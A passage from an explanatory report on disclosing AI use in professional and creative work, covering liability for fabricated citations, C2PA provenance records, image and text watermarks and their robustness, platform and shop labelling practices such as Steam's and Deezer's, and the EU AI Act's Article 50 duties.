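The requirement to disclose planned use might not have caught Deloitte's mistake, because a team quoting for work in December is unlikely to mention how it will format footnotes six months later. The rule limiting teams to approved systems would have been more useful, since the team would have needed permission for the tools it used on the citations. But a consultant who doesn't think of formatting as AI use may not ask for permission either.

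### When paying for mistakes is enough

If professionals are fully liable for their errors, perhaps clients and judges don't need to know which tools they used. Some journal editors make the same argument about authors. The argument works well for invented citations, since anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, and a court can punish the lawyer without establishing how the citation got into the brief.

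Recent penalties may be too small to make lawyers careful. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases and referred her to disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Macintosh Zheng counted 186 Canadian decisions that had flagged fictitious citations by early July 2026, up from 111 in March, although judges may also be checking more closely. Larger fines, or a certificate like Ontario's, seem more promising than a declaration of AI use, because a lawyer who files a brief without checking it is unlikely to be careful about declaring how she wrote it.

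Liability also leaves other people to find the errors. Elrod's court searched online summaries of the cases in the brief for the source of the false quotations. Crampton wanted declarations partly so that the other side would know which citations to check carefully. That would save opponents some work if lawyers complied, but lawyers make only four declarations a year, so opponents have to check everything anyway.

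The argument fails for the libel opinion, because every case in it is real and there may be no error to punish. The magazine still paid for more than three hours that nobody worked, and its unpublished article went to a company it never chose. A rule against false citations doesn't protect it from either. Similarly, if the AI had formatted the references correctly, the department would probably never have learned that Deloitte had broken its own disclosure policy.

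Liability is also a poor substitute for knowing whose judgment you are paying for. If the tram company sues, the magazine can recover its losses from the lawyer only by showing that her advice was negligent, and advice can be wrong without being negligent. If she had mentioned the chatbot, the magazine could have asked her to think the question through herself, or paid for a second opinion before publishing. It could also have asked her about AI when it hired her, and under Formal Opinion 512 she would have had to answer.

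## Can AI tools mark their own output?

The freelancer, the lawyers in Canada's Federal Court and the Deloitte team could all choose not to disclose their use of AI, and only a mistake was likely to reveal it. A toolmaker can make disclosure depend less on honesty by marking its system's output before the user receives it. EU law has required companies that supply generative AI there to do this since 2 August 2026. A company can make its output identifiable with a signed provenance record, a watermark or a log of everything its system has produced.

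### A signed record in the file

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the magazine's art desk makes its tram illustration with ChatGPT, OpenAI's software writes several statements about the image, such as which system made it and when. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the image. The software lists all this in a "claim" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls the whole package a manifest. The software stores it with the image.

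The news app can read the manifest with software that checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture without signing a new manifest, the recalculated hash won't match the one in the manifest. A sample result that OpenAI publishes for its own checking service lists OpenAI as the issuer, "gpt-image" as the model, and the image's date and time to the second.

A valid signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the record's statements are true, so C2PA bases trust on the identity of the signer. Some cameras and editing programs also write these records, so one file can list a photograph, a crop and an AI retouch in order.

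The record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the visible picture into a new file without the attached data, and resizing or converting the image can also remove it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) report in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media platforms often remove attached data automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. The tram picture could therefore reach the commuter without its record even if nobody tried to hide anything.

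A missing record would be informative only if nearly all human work carried a record too. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers would then have to treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion, which seems hard on people whose old cameras can't create one.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In a very simple version, a secret key divides the pixels into two groups, and the software makes one group slightly brighter and the other slightly darker, by too little to see. Someone with the key can compare the average brightness of the two groups, and over a million pixels even a tiny difference is detectable. Cropping the picture removes only some of the evidence.

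SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses one neural network to hide a signal and another to find it. Some other methods put a pattern into the random noise an image generator starts from. In audio, the signal goes into the sound wave. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field, lists SynthID's image watermark as surviving common edits more than 99% of the time, but "common edits" do not include everything people do to files. OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, warns users that cropping, compression and added noise can degrade the signal, and that an audio clip may be too short to check.

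A watermark usually contains much less information than a signed record, but it may still identify the source if the record is lost. It can also help software find the lost record in a database. OpenAI has put both watermarks and signed records on images since May 2026, as *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains, and it added the SynthID watermark to audio in July.

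For a long time, outsiders could do little with these signals. In October 2026, Google opened a SynthID detector to the public. Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, for content from Google and its partners. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it covers four companies. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may be human work or may come from a company the detector doesn't cover.

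### A pattern in the choice of words

A text watermark has to use the words themselves, because text has no pixels to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". A language model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. It still looks random to a reader, but the company can later check whether a text's words fit the key.

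The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simplified scheme. Suppose that at every word the key marks half the vocabulary as favoured, and the model is nudged into picking a favoured word 60% of the time. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, picks one about 50% of the time. In a passage of *n* words, the detector counts the favoured words and calculates

z = (favoured words − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

The z-score is the distance from the human average in standard deviations. In 400 words, a human would use about 200 favoured words and the model about 240, so z is 4, a score human writing would almost never reach by chance. In 50 words, a human would use about 25 and the model about 30, so z is only 1.4. About one human passage in ten would score at least that high by chance.

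Changing one word also spoils the test for words after it, because the key uses the preceding words. If the key uses the previous four, one change affects that word and the next four. Changing a tenth of the words at random leaves about 59% of the word choices testable, and changing a quarter leaves about 24%. In the 400-word passage, z would fall from 4 to about 2.4 in the first case and about 0.9 in the second. Translating the passage into another language replaces every word, so none of the original word choices can be tested.

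Commercial systems are subtler. In SynthID-Text, the version for prose, the model draws several candidate words with its normal probabilities, and a knockout tournament based on the key selects one. Anthropic uses a version of this method. OpenAI announced its own, textGrain, in October 2026. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain paper, explained the principle in an interview reported by 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", half of the possible keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The odds are unchanged when averaged over all keys, but anyone with the right key can detect the shift.

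OpenAI's test results come from that interview and from Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words. 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words. All the tests had a target of mistakenly flagging no more than 1% of unmarked passages.

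| Watermark and text | Length | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, psychology | 200 tokens | About 80% |
| textGrain, psychology | 400 tokens | About 95% |
| textGrain, editing test, before changes | 400 tokens | 92% |
| The same, 10% of words replaced | 400 tokens | 66% |
| The same, 25% of words replaced | 400 tokens | 17% |
| SynthID-Text, prose | 200 tokens | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, prose | 400 tokens | 56% to 59% |

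The table doesn't show that textGrain is better, because the models, texts and detectors differed. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for its watermark, with 0.1% false positives, again in the company's own tests. Nemecek and colleagues complain that there is no agreed protocol for comparing such results.

Mathematics and computer code are harder to mark because the model often has only one acceptable next word. After "2 + 2 =", for example, the watermarking key can't change the next word without making the answer wrong. On code, the SynthID-Text detector did little better than chance.

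### Logs kept by the toolmaker

A toolmaker could also keep a copy of its tool's output instead of marking it. When an editor submitted a suspicious paragraph, the company would search its log for a match. The EU's AI Act mentions logging as one possible method, and YouTube already identifies copyrighted material similarly, by comparing uploads with a database of known works.

The log is stored outside the file, so a screenshot or conversion can't remove it. A search that allowed for differences in wording might also recognise a paragraph after the freelancer edited it. But if she had written the paragraph herself and asked the chatbot only to correct the commas, the log would contain nearly the same paragraph. The company would need to compare the chatbot's answer with what she had typed before it could tell an editor anything useful.

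Such searches would also cover confidential conversations such as the libel lawyer's. Anthropic tells customers that its watermark contains no information about them or their chats, and OpenAI's text detector doesn't reveal a user's identity or prompts. Searchable logs would make such promises much harder to keep. Both companies' 2026 statements on marking describe signed records and watermarks instead.

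### How many tools mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 popular image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they checked the images for metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the companies' documentation. Nineteen systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, but five of those marked only some of the images. Nine systems added a visible mark, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases by paying.

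Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, the highest rate of any group. Of the 15 systems that openly used another company's model through a paid connection, six did. Marks were less common still among the ten systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where two marked their output, and among the 15 apps that sold an undisclosed model under their own brand, where three did. Marks therefore often disappeared between the company that built the model and the company that offered it to the public.

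The 38% could be too low, because the researchers could find a secret watermark only if its owner had released a detector or mentioned it. The figure also gives an obscure phone app the same weight as ChatGPT. The biggest companies were more likely to mark their output, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than the share of tools that add one. The EU duty did not yet apply in 2025.

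Companies have since made many announcements about marking, but these are their own accounts, not repeat tests. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark text worldwide, although the mark may fail on six older ones if a customer changes certain settings. OpenAI watermarks text automatically only in the EU, and businesses that build on its models can choose whether to switch the watermarks on.

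Text watermarking has come this far only because of a law. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but did not release it, citing false positives, the ease of removing the mark and the possible stigma for non-native speakers who rely on AI. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that it would damage the text. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public watermarking software on two models and found no measurable difference to prose. The mark lowered the share of correct computer programs by about three percentage points on one model and not at all on the other. They did not test Claude itself because outsiders can't compare its answers with and without the mark, so people still have to take a company's statement that it marks everything largely on trust.

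Checking text for a watermark is also difficult. Anthropic gives access to its detector mainly to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI approves applicants case by case. Each company has its own key, so an editor who finds no Claude watermark still doesn't know whether ChatGPT wrote the passage. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five criteria for a good text mark: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and detection across companies. For now, a magazine that wanted to check every freelancer would need several approvals and would still miss text from many tools.

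### What the user kept

A duty on toolmakers to mark output is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can supply a watermark with the model but can't make others use it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in images from many systems built on Stability AI and Black Forest Labs models, although both developers provide one. People are less likely to leave the watermark out by accident if it is built into the model itself, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined person with full access to the model.

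This objection is serious if the aim is to stop propaganda or fraud, but it matters less for the freelancer, who uses an ordinary chatbot and isn't trying to avoid having the output marked.

When the freelancer pastes the tram history into her draft, the pattern in the words is copied too, but there is no file to carry a signed record. Suppose the two paragraphs are 250 words of a 2,000-word feature and she has changed nothing. In the simplified scheme, those paragraphs alone would give a z of about 3.2, enough to flag them. The whole feature would score only about 1.1, because her own words dilute the signal. The detector would therefore help only if the editor already suspected the right paragraphs. Even that might not be enough, since she did change some of the wording.

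A text watermark also shows who chose the words, which is often a poor guide to who did the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a historian writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the article carries a full watermark. But there is no watermark on an article that the freelancer writes up herself, even if she took her whole angle from a chatbot. A rule based on watermarks would expose the historian, who owes readers much less of an explanation than the freelancer does.

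*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of marks for images, audio and video, discloses that Claude drafted the manuscript, wrote analysis code and searched for references, while its authors designed the study, supervised the measurements and edited the text. A watermark could have revealed at most that Claude had some part in the wording. Neither a watermark nor a signed record could have shown who designed the study, so the authors had to state that themselves.

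So a duty on toolmakers suits images, audio and video that people publish more or less as the system made them. The tram illustration is a good example because the generator made the whole picture, a watermark can survive until the picture reaches the app, and the commuter mainly wants to know whether it is AI-generated. The duty can't replace the freelancer's own account of AI's part in edited prose, research or ideas. Long text published straight from a model, such as an automated weather report, is in between. A watermark would often be detectable, but the company publishing the report already knows that AI wrote it and could say so in a few words.

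## What can platforms and shops do that creators cannot?

Platforms and shops decide whether a hidden mark in a work, such as a watermark in an illustration, appears to viewers as a label. A shop can also refuse to sell a work until its creator answers questions about AI, rank it lower in search results, or remove it. Creators and the companies behind image generators have none of these powers.

Distributors find out about AI use by asking creators or checking the work. At least one large shop asks but never shows buyers the creators' answers.

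| Service | Where the information comes from | What the audience sees |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (games) | Developers' answers to a compulsory questionnaire | A statement on the game's page |
| Spotify (music) | Credits that record labels may choose to supply | The credit, if there is one |
| Kindle Direct Publishing (books) | Authors' answers to a compulsory question | Nothing |
| Deezer (music) | Deezer's own detector | A tag on the album |
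| YouTube, TikTok, Meta | Creators' declarations and signals in the file | A label, some of the time |

### Steam prints the developer's answer

Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, has asked developers about their use of AI since January 2024. They answer before the game goes on sale, in the same questionnaire that covers violence and sex. Valve's guide to the questionnaire, *Content Survey*, separates material made with AI before release from material that an AI system generates during play. For the second kind, developers must also explain how they stop the system from producing anything illegal. Steam shows much of the answer on the game's page.

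In January 2026, Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form. Developers now have to declare AI content only if they use it in marketing or if it "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Valve's examples include artwork, sound, narrative and translation. It said the form does not focus on efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools.

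Suppose two people make a tram-driving game. They would have to declare AI-generated posters at the tram stops, an AI translation into German and an AI picture on the store page. They would not have to declare that a coding assistant helped fix the code for the brakes, or that they used AI sketches players never see. If passengers chat with the driver through a language model, the developers would have to explain that separately, because it is live generation.

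Some developers disclose more than this. The studio remaking *Tomb Raider* put an AI disclosure on its page while describing the finished content as "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* finds this puzzling, because a game with no AI content shouldn't need a disclosure. Other developers write statements that reveal very little. The shooter *Arc Raiders* has drawn criticism for its heavy use of AI voices. Its Steam statement, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Opposing Steam's AI disclosures*, is that the developers "may use procedural- and AI-based tools to assist with content creation", which wouldn't tell a shopper about the voices.

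Valve checks developers' AI disclosures, but its reviewers have limited evidence. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) reports that Valve told developers in November 2026 that its reviewers look at whether they have properly disclosed AI use before a game's release. The reviewers can compare the disclosure form only with the finished game and the store page, and a poster in a game may look the same whether a person or AI made it. Developers also have a motive not to disclose AI use. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed it.

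Some big games have got past the check. Notebookcheck's *Crimson Desert player denied Steam refund for post-release date generative AI disclosure* (2026) reports that *Crimson Desert* disclosed its use of generative AI only after release, and that Steam refused a refund to a player who complained. The publisher of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* had not mentioned the game's AI-generated emblems, and one player did get a refund, even though he had finished the campaign. Whether a player gets a refund seems to depend on who handles the request.

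### Half of October's games

Because Steam's disclosures are public, outsiders can count them. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) reports a Reddit user's count covering about 63,600 games released since January 2024. Developers disclosed AI content in 1.7% of games released in January 2024, 26.4% of those released in October 2025 and 49.9% of those released in October 2026. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives figures from the database SteamDB, and GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives a third count that excludes adult-only games.

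| Count | Released in 2024 | Released in 2025 | Released in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% |
| SteamDB | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% |
| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% |

The counts agree closely, and the share kept rising after Valve narrowed the question. All three are minimums because they exclude developers who used AI but didn't disclose it.

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, argued in November 2025 that an AI label makes no sense in a game shop because AI will be "involved in nearly all future production". He went further in June 2026, calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" that makes a game a target for hostile players, as VGC's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam* reports. Sweeney has an interest in the matter because Epic runs a shop that competes with Steam and had no comparable label when he first objected. Epic is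 also building AI models into Unreal Engine 6, the software it supplies to other developers. His prediction still deserves an answer, and the 49.9% figure makes it look much more plausible than it did when he made it.

Sweeney's argument looks weaker if we count the games that people play. Among 2026 releases, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, compared with only 14% of those with at least 1,000. Most new releases have almost no audience. Only 1,925 of 11,127 new games, demos and add-ons in one recent month ever had more than ten people playing at once, according to Alinea Analytics figures quoted by GamesRadar+. So most of the popular games a shopper chooses among carry no disclosure. Part of the gap in disclosure rates may come from bigger studios not disclosing their AI use, in which case the label is failing for a different reason from the one Sweeney gives.

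Even if every developer disclosed some AI use, the statements could still differ. In the Reddit count, 63% of disclosures mentioned art, 30% text or translation, 21% music and 7% voices, while 8% of the games used AI only on the store page. A player who minds AI voices but not AI translation can use such details. Sweeney's objection is therefore much stronger against a one-word tag than against a written statement, provided the statement is more specific than the one for *Arc Raiders*. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of Steam reviews, found that players gave developers no credit for partial honesty, such as admitting to AI audio when players could see AI flaws in the pictures. It recommends that disclosures name the AI-generated assets and describe what people did to them.

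Written statements are harder to search, though. Steam has no option to hide games with AI content, and users have been asking for one. In February 2026 a programmer released a browser extension that lets shoppers see the disclosure without scrolling. Itch.io, a smaller shop, recently added an AI filter (McFerran, 2026, *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*). A filter relies on a yes-or-no answer, so it would hide the tram game for one AI picture on its store page, along with games that AI made almost entirely.

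Most game workers accept the label but disagree about its scope. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey in which 88.4% supported disclosure and close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume.

### Spotify's optional credits

Spotify also shows audiences what creators report, but the system is voluntary and leaves the classification to the labels, as Wieduwilt points out in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*. Its AI credits depend on record labels, and the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs, filling in a field in a format from DDEX, a music industry standards body. The format can separate AI vocals from AI instruments, so a credit can be quite informative.

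When credits are voluntary, a singer who used AI for a string section may be happy to disclose it, but someone who uploads hundreds of generated songs to collect royalties has no reason to. Listeners therefore can't conclude much from a missing credit, which could mean that the song is human work or that nobody filled in the credit. Steam makes developers complete a disclosure form, so a developer who wants to hide AI content has to leave it out of their answers.

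### Amazon asks and keeps the answer

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), added a question about AI-generated content in September 2023, after months of discussions with the Authors Guild. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations whenever they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* reports that text still counts as AI-generated even if the author edited it substantially. Authors needn't declare AI assistance, such as using AI to brainstorm or check the grammar of their own writing.

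If the freelancer collected her transport articles in a Kindle book, she would have to declare the two paragraphs on the old tram network, however much she had edited them. She would not have to declare that a chatbot had suggested the angle for the whole book. KDP's question requires more disclosure about wording than many journals' rules do, and less about ideas.

Buyers still do not see what authors tell Amazon about their AI use. ScribeCount's 2026 guide for self-publishing authors says this information goes only to Amazon's internal records and does not affect royalties or search ranking. Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now* agrees, and adds that enforcement increased in April 2026 and that Amazon can remove an undeclared title without warning and close the accounts of repeat offenders. Both companies sell services to authors, so Writeo's account of tougher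 enforcement warrants some caution, but neither has an obvious reason to misstate what appears on the product page.

Keeping the answer private has some advantages. Authors who declare AI use on KDP don't risk losing readers over it, whereas developers who declare it on Steam risk losing customers, so authors may answer more honestly. Amazon could also use the answers to decide which books to examine. But outsiders can't see or count the answers, so they can't test whether authors are honest. Readers who object to AI prose have the best claim to the information, yet they buy books without it. Amazon could publish yearly totals without exposing any author, which would at least let people compare the declarations with other estimates of AI use.

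### Deezer runs its own detector

Asking people whether they used AI works badly when they are trying to cheat. Since early 2025, Deezer, a French music-streaming service, has instead run an AI detector on the music it receives, and since June of that year it has labelled AI music for listeners. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the company reports that it now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In April it received about 75,000 a day, or 44% of uploads.

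Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its playlists and automatic recommendations, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. It has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes them from search results too. In July it announced plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

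Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically meaning that software played the tracks to earn royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of these tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer's own policy helps keep that share low, so it doesn't reliably show what listeners would choose without it.

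Labels are useful here because listeners can't easily identify AI songs by ear. Deezer commissioned Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a test with two AI songs and one real one. Random guessing should have produced a better score, so many people must have mistaken the AI songs for human work. Eighty percent wanted clear labels on music that is entirely AI-generated.

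The detector checks audio for patterns that distinguish synthetic sound from recordings. It covers the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and Deezer can add others if it has examples of their output. The company is also working on detecting output from generators it has no examples from.

If a woman sings lyrics that a chatbot wrote while her brother plays guitar, the recording contains no synthetic audio to detect, so the song would probably pass as human. Deezer's announcement doesn't cover this song, because its tag is for fully AI-generated music. An untagged song may therefore still involve AI. Conversely, if a songwriter who can't sing writes every word herself and has Suno perform them, Deezer would presumably tag the track as fully AI-generated, even though she did the part of the work that many listeners care about most.

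Detection errors do more harm when a distributor restricts flagged work as well as labeling it. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 human tracks a day. If its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 90 tracks a day, or more than 30,000 a year, would disappear from recommendations. A musician can put up with a wrong label for a week while someone corrects it, but if her song isn't recommended the week it comes out, she might not recover the audience she would have found.

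### YouTube, TikTok and Meta ask and check

The large social platforms ask users to declare AI material and also label some of it automatically. In 2024, YouTube introduced a rule asking creators to declare realistic footage they had made or altered with AI, such as a real building that appears to be on fire. It exempted scripts and ideas from a chatbot. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also ask users to declare realistic AI material. All three add automatic labels mostly when a file carries a provenance record or another signal from the toolmaker.

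Anyone can test the automatic labels by posting AI images and checking whether they get labelled. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put up 516 posts containing AI images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. None of the three companies that responded disputed the findings.

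Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether an image was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

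The Washington Post got worse results in an earlier test, summarised in *Platform Transparency Falters*. It posted one AI video on eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed the use of AI, in a place where few viewers would look.

Some of the misses have a technical cause. Meta's generator marks images with a field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram reads that field, but according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently do not, so they missed images that Instagram recognised. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records instead. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that it did not seem to add those records to its own output. Other misses are deliberate. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally,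 much as Amazon does with its authors' answers.

The audits measure how many AI images go unlabelled, but not how often platforms label ordinary photographs as AI. They also predate the EU's marking duty of August 2026, which may have raised labelling rates since. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items, according to Billo's guide for advertisers, *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, but we can't tell what share that is without knowing how many AI items were posted.

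Indicator used ordinary files from companies that say they mark their output, which should be the easiest to recognise. A platform that misses half of these will probably do worse with unmarked files from an open-weight model.

### What the distributor never saw

Deezer is the strongest case for making distributors responsible for disclosure. Nobody could ask the people behind 90,000 tracks a day whether they used AI, and those committing fraud would lie. A single detector can check every track the same way, and Deezer can back its labels with penalties such as withholding royalties. YouTube has similar power, and it banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money over AI videos of fake court verdicts. It did so only after Indicator reported on them in February 2026, which suggests that platforms able to remove deceptive work don't necessarily do so early.

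A distributor can also give all its creators one disclosure format. Every Steam disclosure appears in the same section of the page, so shoppers only have to learn once where to look. This consistency doesn't extend to other platforms. The commuter might see the same generated image of a tram with a label on LinkedIn and without one on Instagram, and reasonably conclude that the one on Instagram was a photograph.

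The main argument against relying on distributors is that they rarely see the work being made, and their rules reflect this. Valve asks about what players consume, Deezer tests the sound, and YouTube asks about footage that looks real. These limits are sensible for companies that can examine only the finished work, and they suit buyers who object to AI pictures or voices, but they do little for someone who wants to know whether the ideas in a book or the design of a game came from a chatbot. Only KDP asks about AI text that the author has since rewritten. That text may be gone by the time the book arrives, and KDP has to take the author's word that it was ever there.

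Distributors also earn money from the work they would label. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate that Steam games with AI disclosures have grossed $660 million in total, and Valve takes a share of its sales. A label that drove many buyers away would cost Valve money, although so far it has kept the label despite Sweeney's criticism. Deezer, by contrast, has reasons to draw attention to AI music. Fraudulent streams take royalties from its other musicians, and since January 2026 it has licensed its detector to other companies, so it gains customers when the industry worries about AI music. Its figures may well be right, but they could also help it sell the detector.

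Outsiders can check some of these companies much more easily than others. Three separate counts of Steam's disclosures agree because Valve publishes them, and Indicator needed only a few accounts and some generated pictures to find out what Instagram was missing. An auditor could test Deezer by uploading a few hundred songs of known origin, including human recordings, and counting both wrong and missing tags. An auditor could also publish test books through KDP, but would still learn nothing because Amazon keeps publishers' answers about AI use private.

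## How do laws divide the duty?

Valve could drop its AI questionnaire, and Amazon could start showing buyers what authors told it, because each shop writes its own rules. Governments have begun to set rules that companies can't change. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on toolmakers ("providers") and on people and organisations that use AI under their own authority for professional purposes ("deployers"). China also binds platforms and ordinary users, India relies mainly on platforms, and California starts with toolmakers.

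### What Article 50 requires

For creative and professional work, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty between toolmakers and deployers. Toolmakers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, so that software can recognise it. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, as well as AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain both duties at length. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but they were written for the regulators who will enforce the article.

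The marking duty covers summaries, and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning, but not standard editing, such as correcting grammar or lightly polishing style. So the company behind the freelancer's grammar tool doesn't have to mark her corrected commas, but the chatbot company must mark the two paragraphs on the old tram network. Specialists already disagree about some cases, including AI translation. The European Commission lists it as exempt, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's table of the rules, lists it as not exempt.

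A deployer can't rely on the toolmaker's hidden mark, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software by the time they first encounter the work. If the magazine's tram illustration is a deepfake, the magazine has to print a label even if the image generator has already watermarked the file.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. It covers AI images, audio and video that closely imitate existing people, things, places or events and that someone could mistake for real. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, and the deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. A photorealistic picture of a new tram on the city's main street would probably qualify, because readers of a news feature could take it for a photograph, but a cartoon of it probably wouldn't.

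Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional get a lighter rule. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor must still disclose the de-aging, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the film. According to Orrick, a line in the end credits is not enough on its own. When a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies.

Article 50's text duty covers only published writing that informs the public about matters of public interest. Those matters include politics, public services, health, science and any cultural development that people might debate, so the tram feature qualifies. The duty doesn't cover a fantasy novel or a consultant's advice to a client, and it would not have required the libel lawyer to tell the magazine that she had used a chatbot.

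### Who counts as the deployer

Under EU law, a newspaper's reporters are not separate deployers when they use AI under its instructions and control, so the duty falls on the newspaper. The European Commission adds that the newspaper keeps the duty if it brings in a freelancer to operate the system on its behalf. This largely settles whether the reporter or the publication has to tell readers, at least when the publication decided to use AI.

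The tram freelancer chose the chatbot herself, and the magazine didn't know about it. In the guidelines' example, a company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, the freelancer is probably the deployer of the chatbot, and the magazine is the deployer only of the image generator. She can't claim to be a private user, because freelance work counts as professional.

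Private users have no duty to disclose AI use, even when they publish the results. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, although the tool's maker must still mark the file. People who regularly earn money from such videos must label them.

Platforms that only carry other people's material are not deployers either. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. A hobbyist's convincing fake could therefore reach millions of people unlabelled without anyone breaking Article 50. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, and lists labelling deepfakes as one possible way to do so.

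But when the news app puts its own AI summary above the tram feature, the app is the deployer of that summary, so it must label the summary unless the exemption for reviewed text applies.

### What counts as human review

Deployers don't have to label text if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text, so a magazine can't use it for a deepfake illustration, even if its editors reviewed the image.

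Under the European Commission's reading, a reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief exercises the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It isn't enough to have a spelling check, a written policy, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication and should be easy for readers to identify and contact.

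The guidelines apply these conditions to several examples.

| AI text | Does it need a label? |
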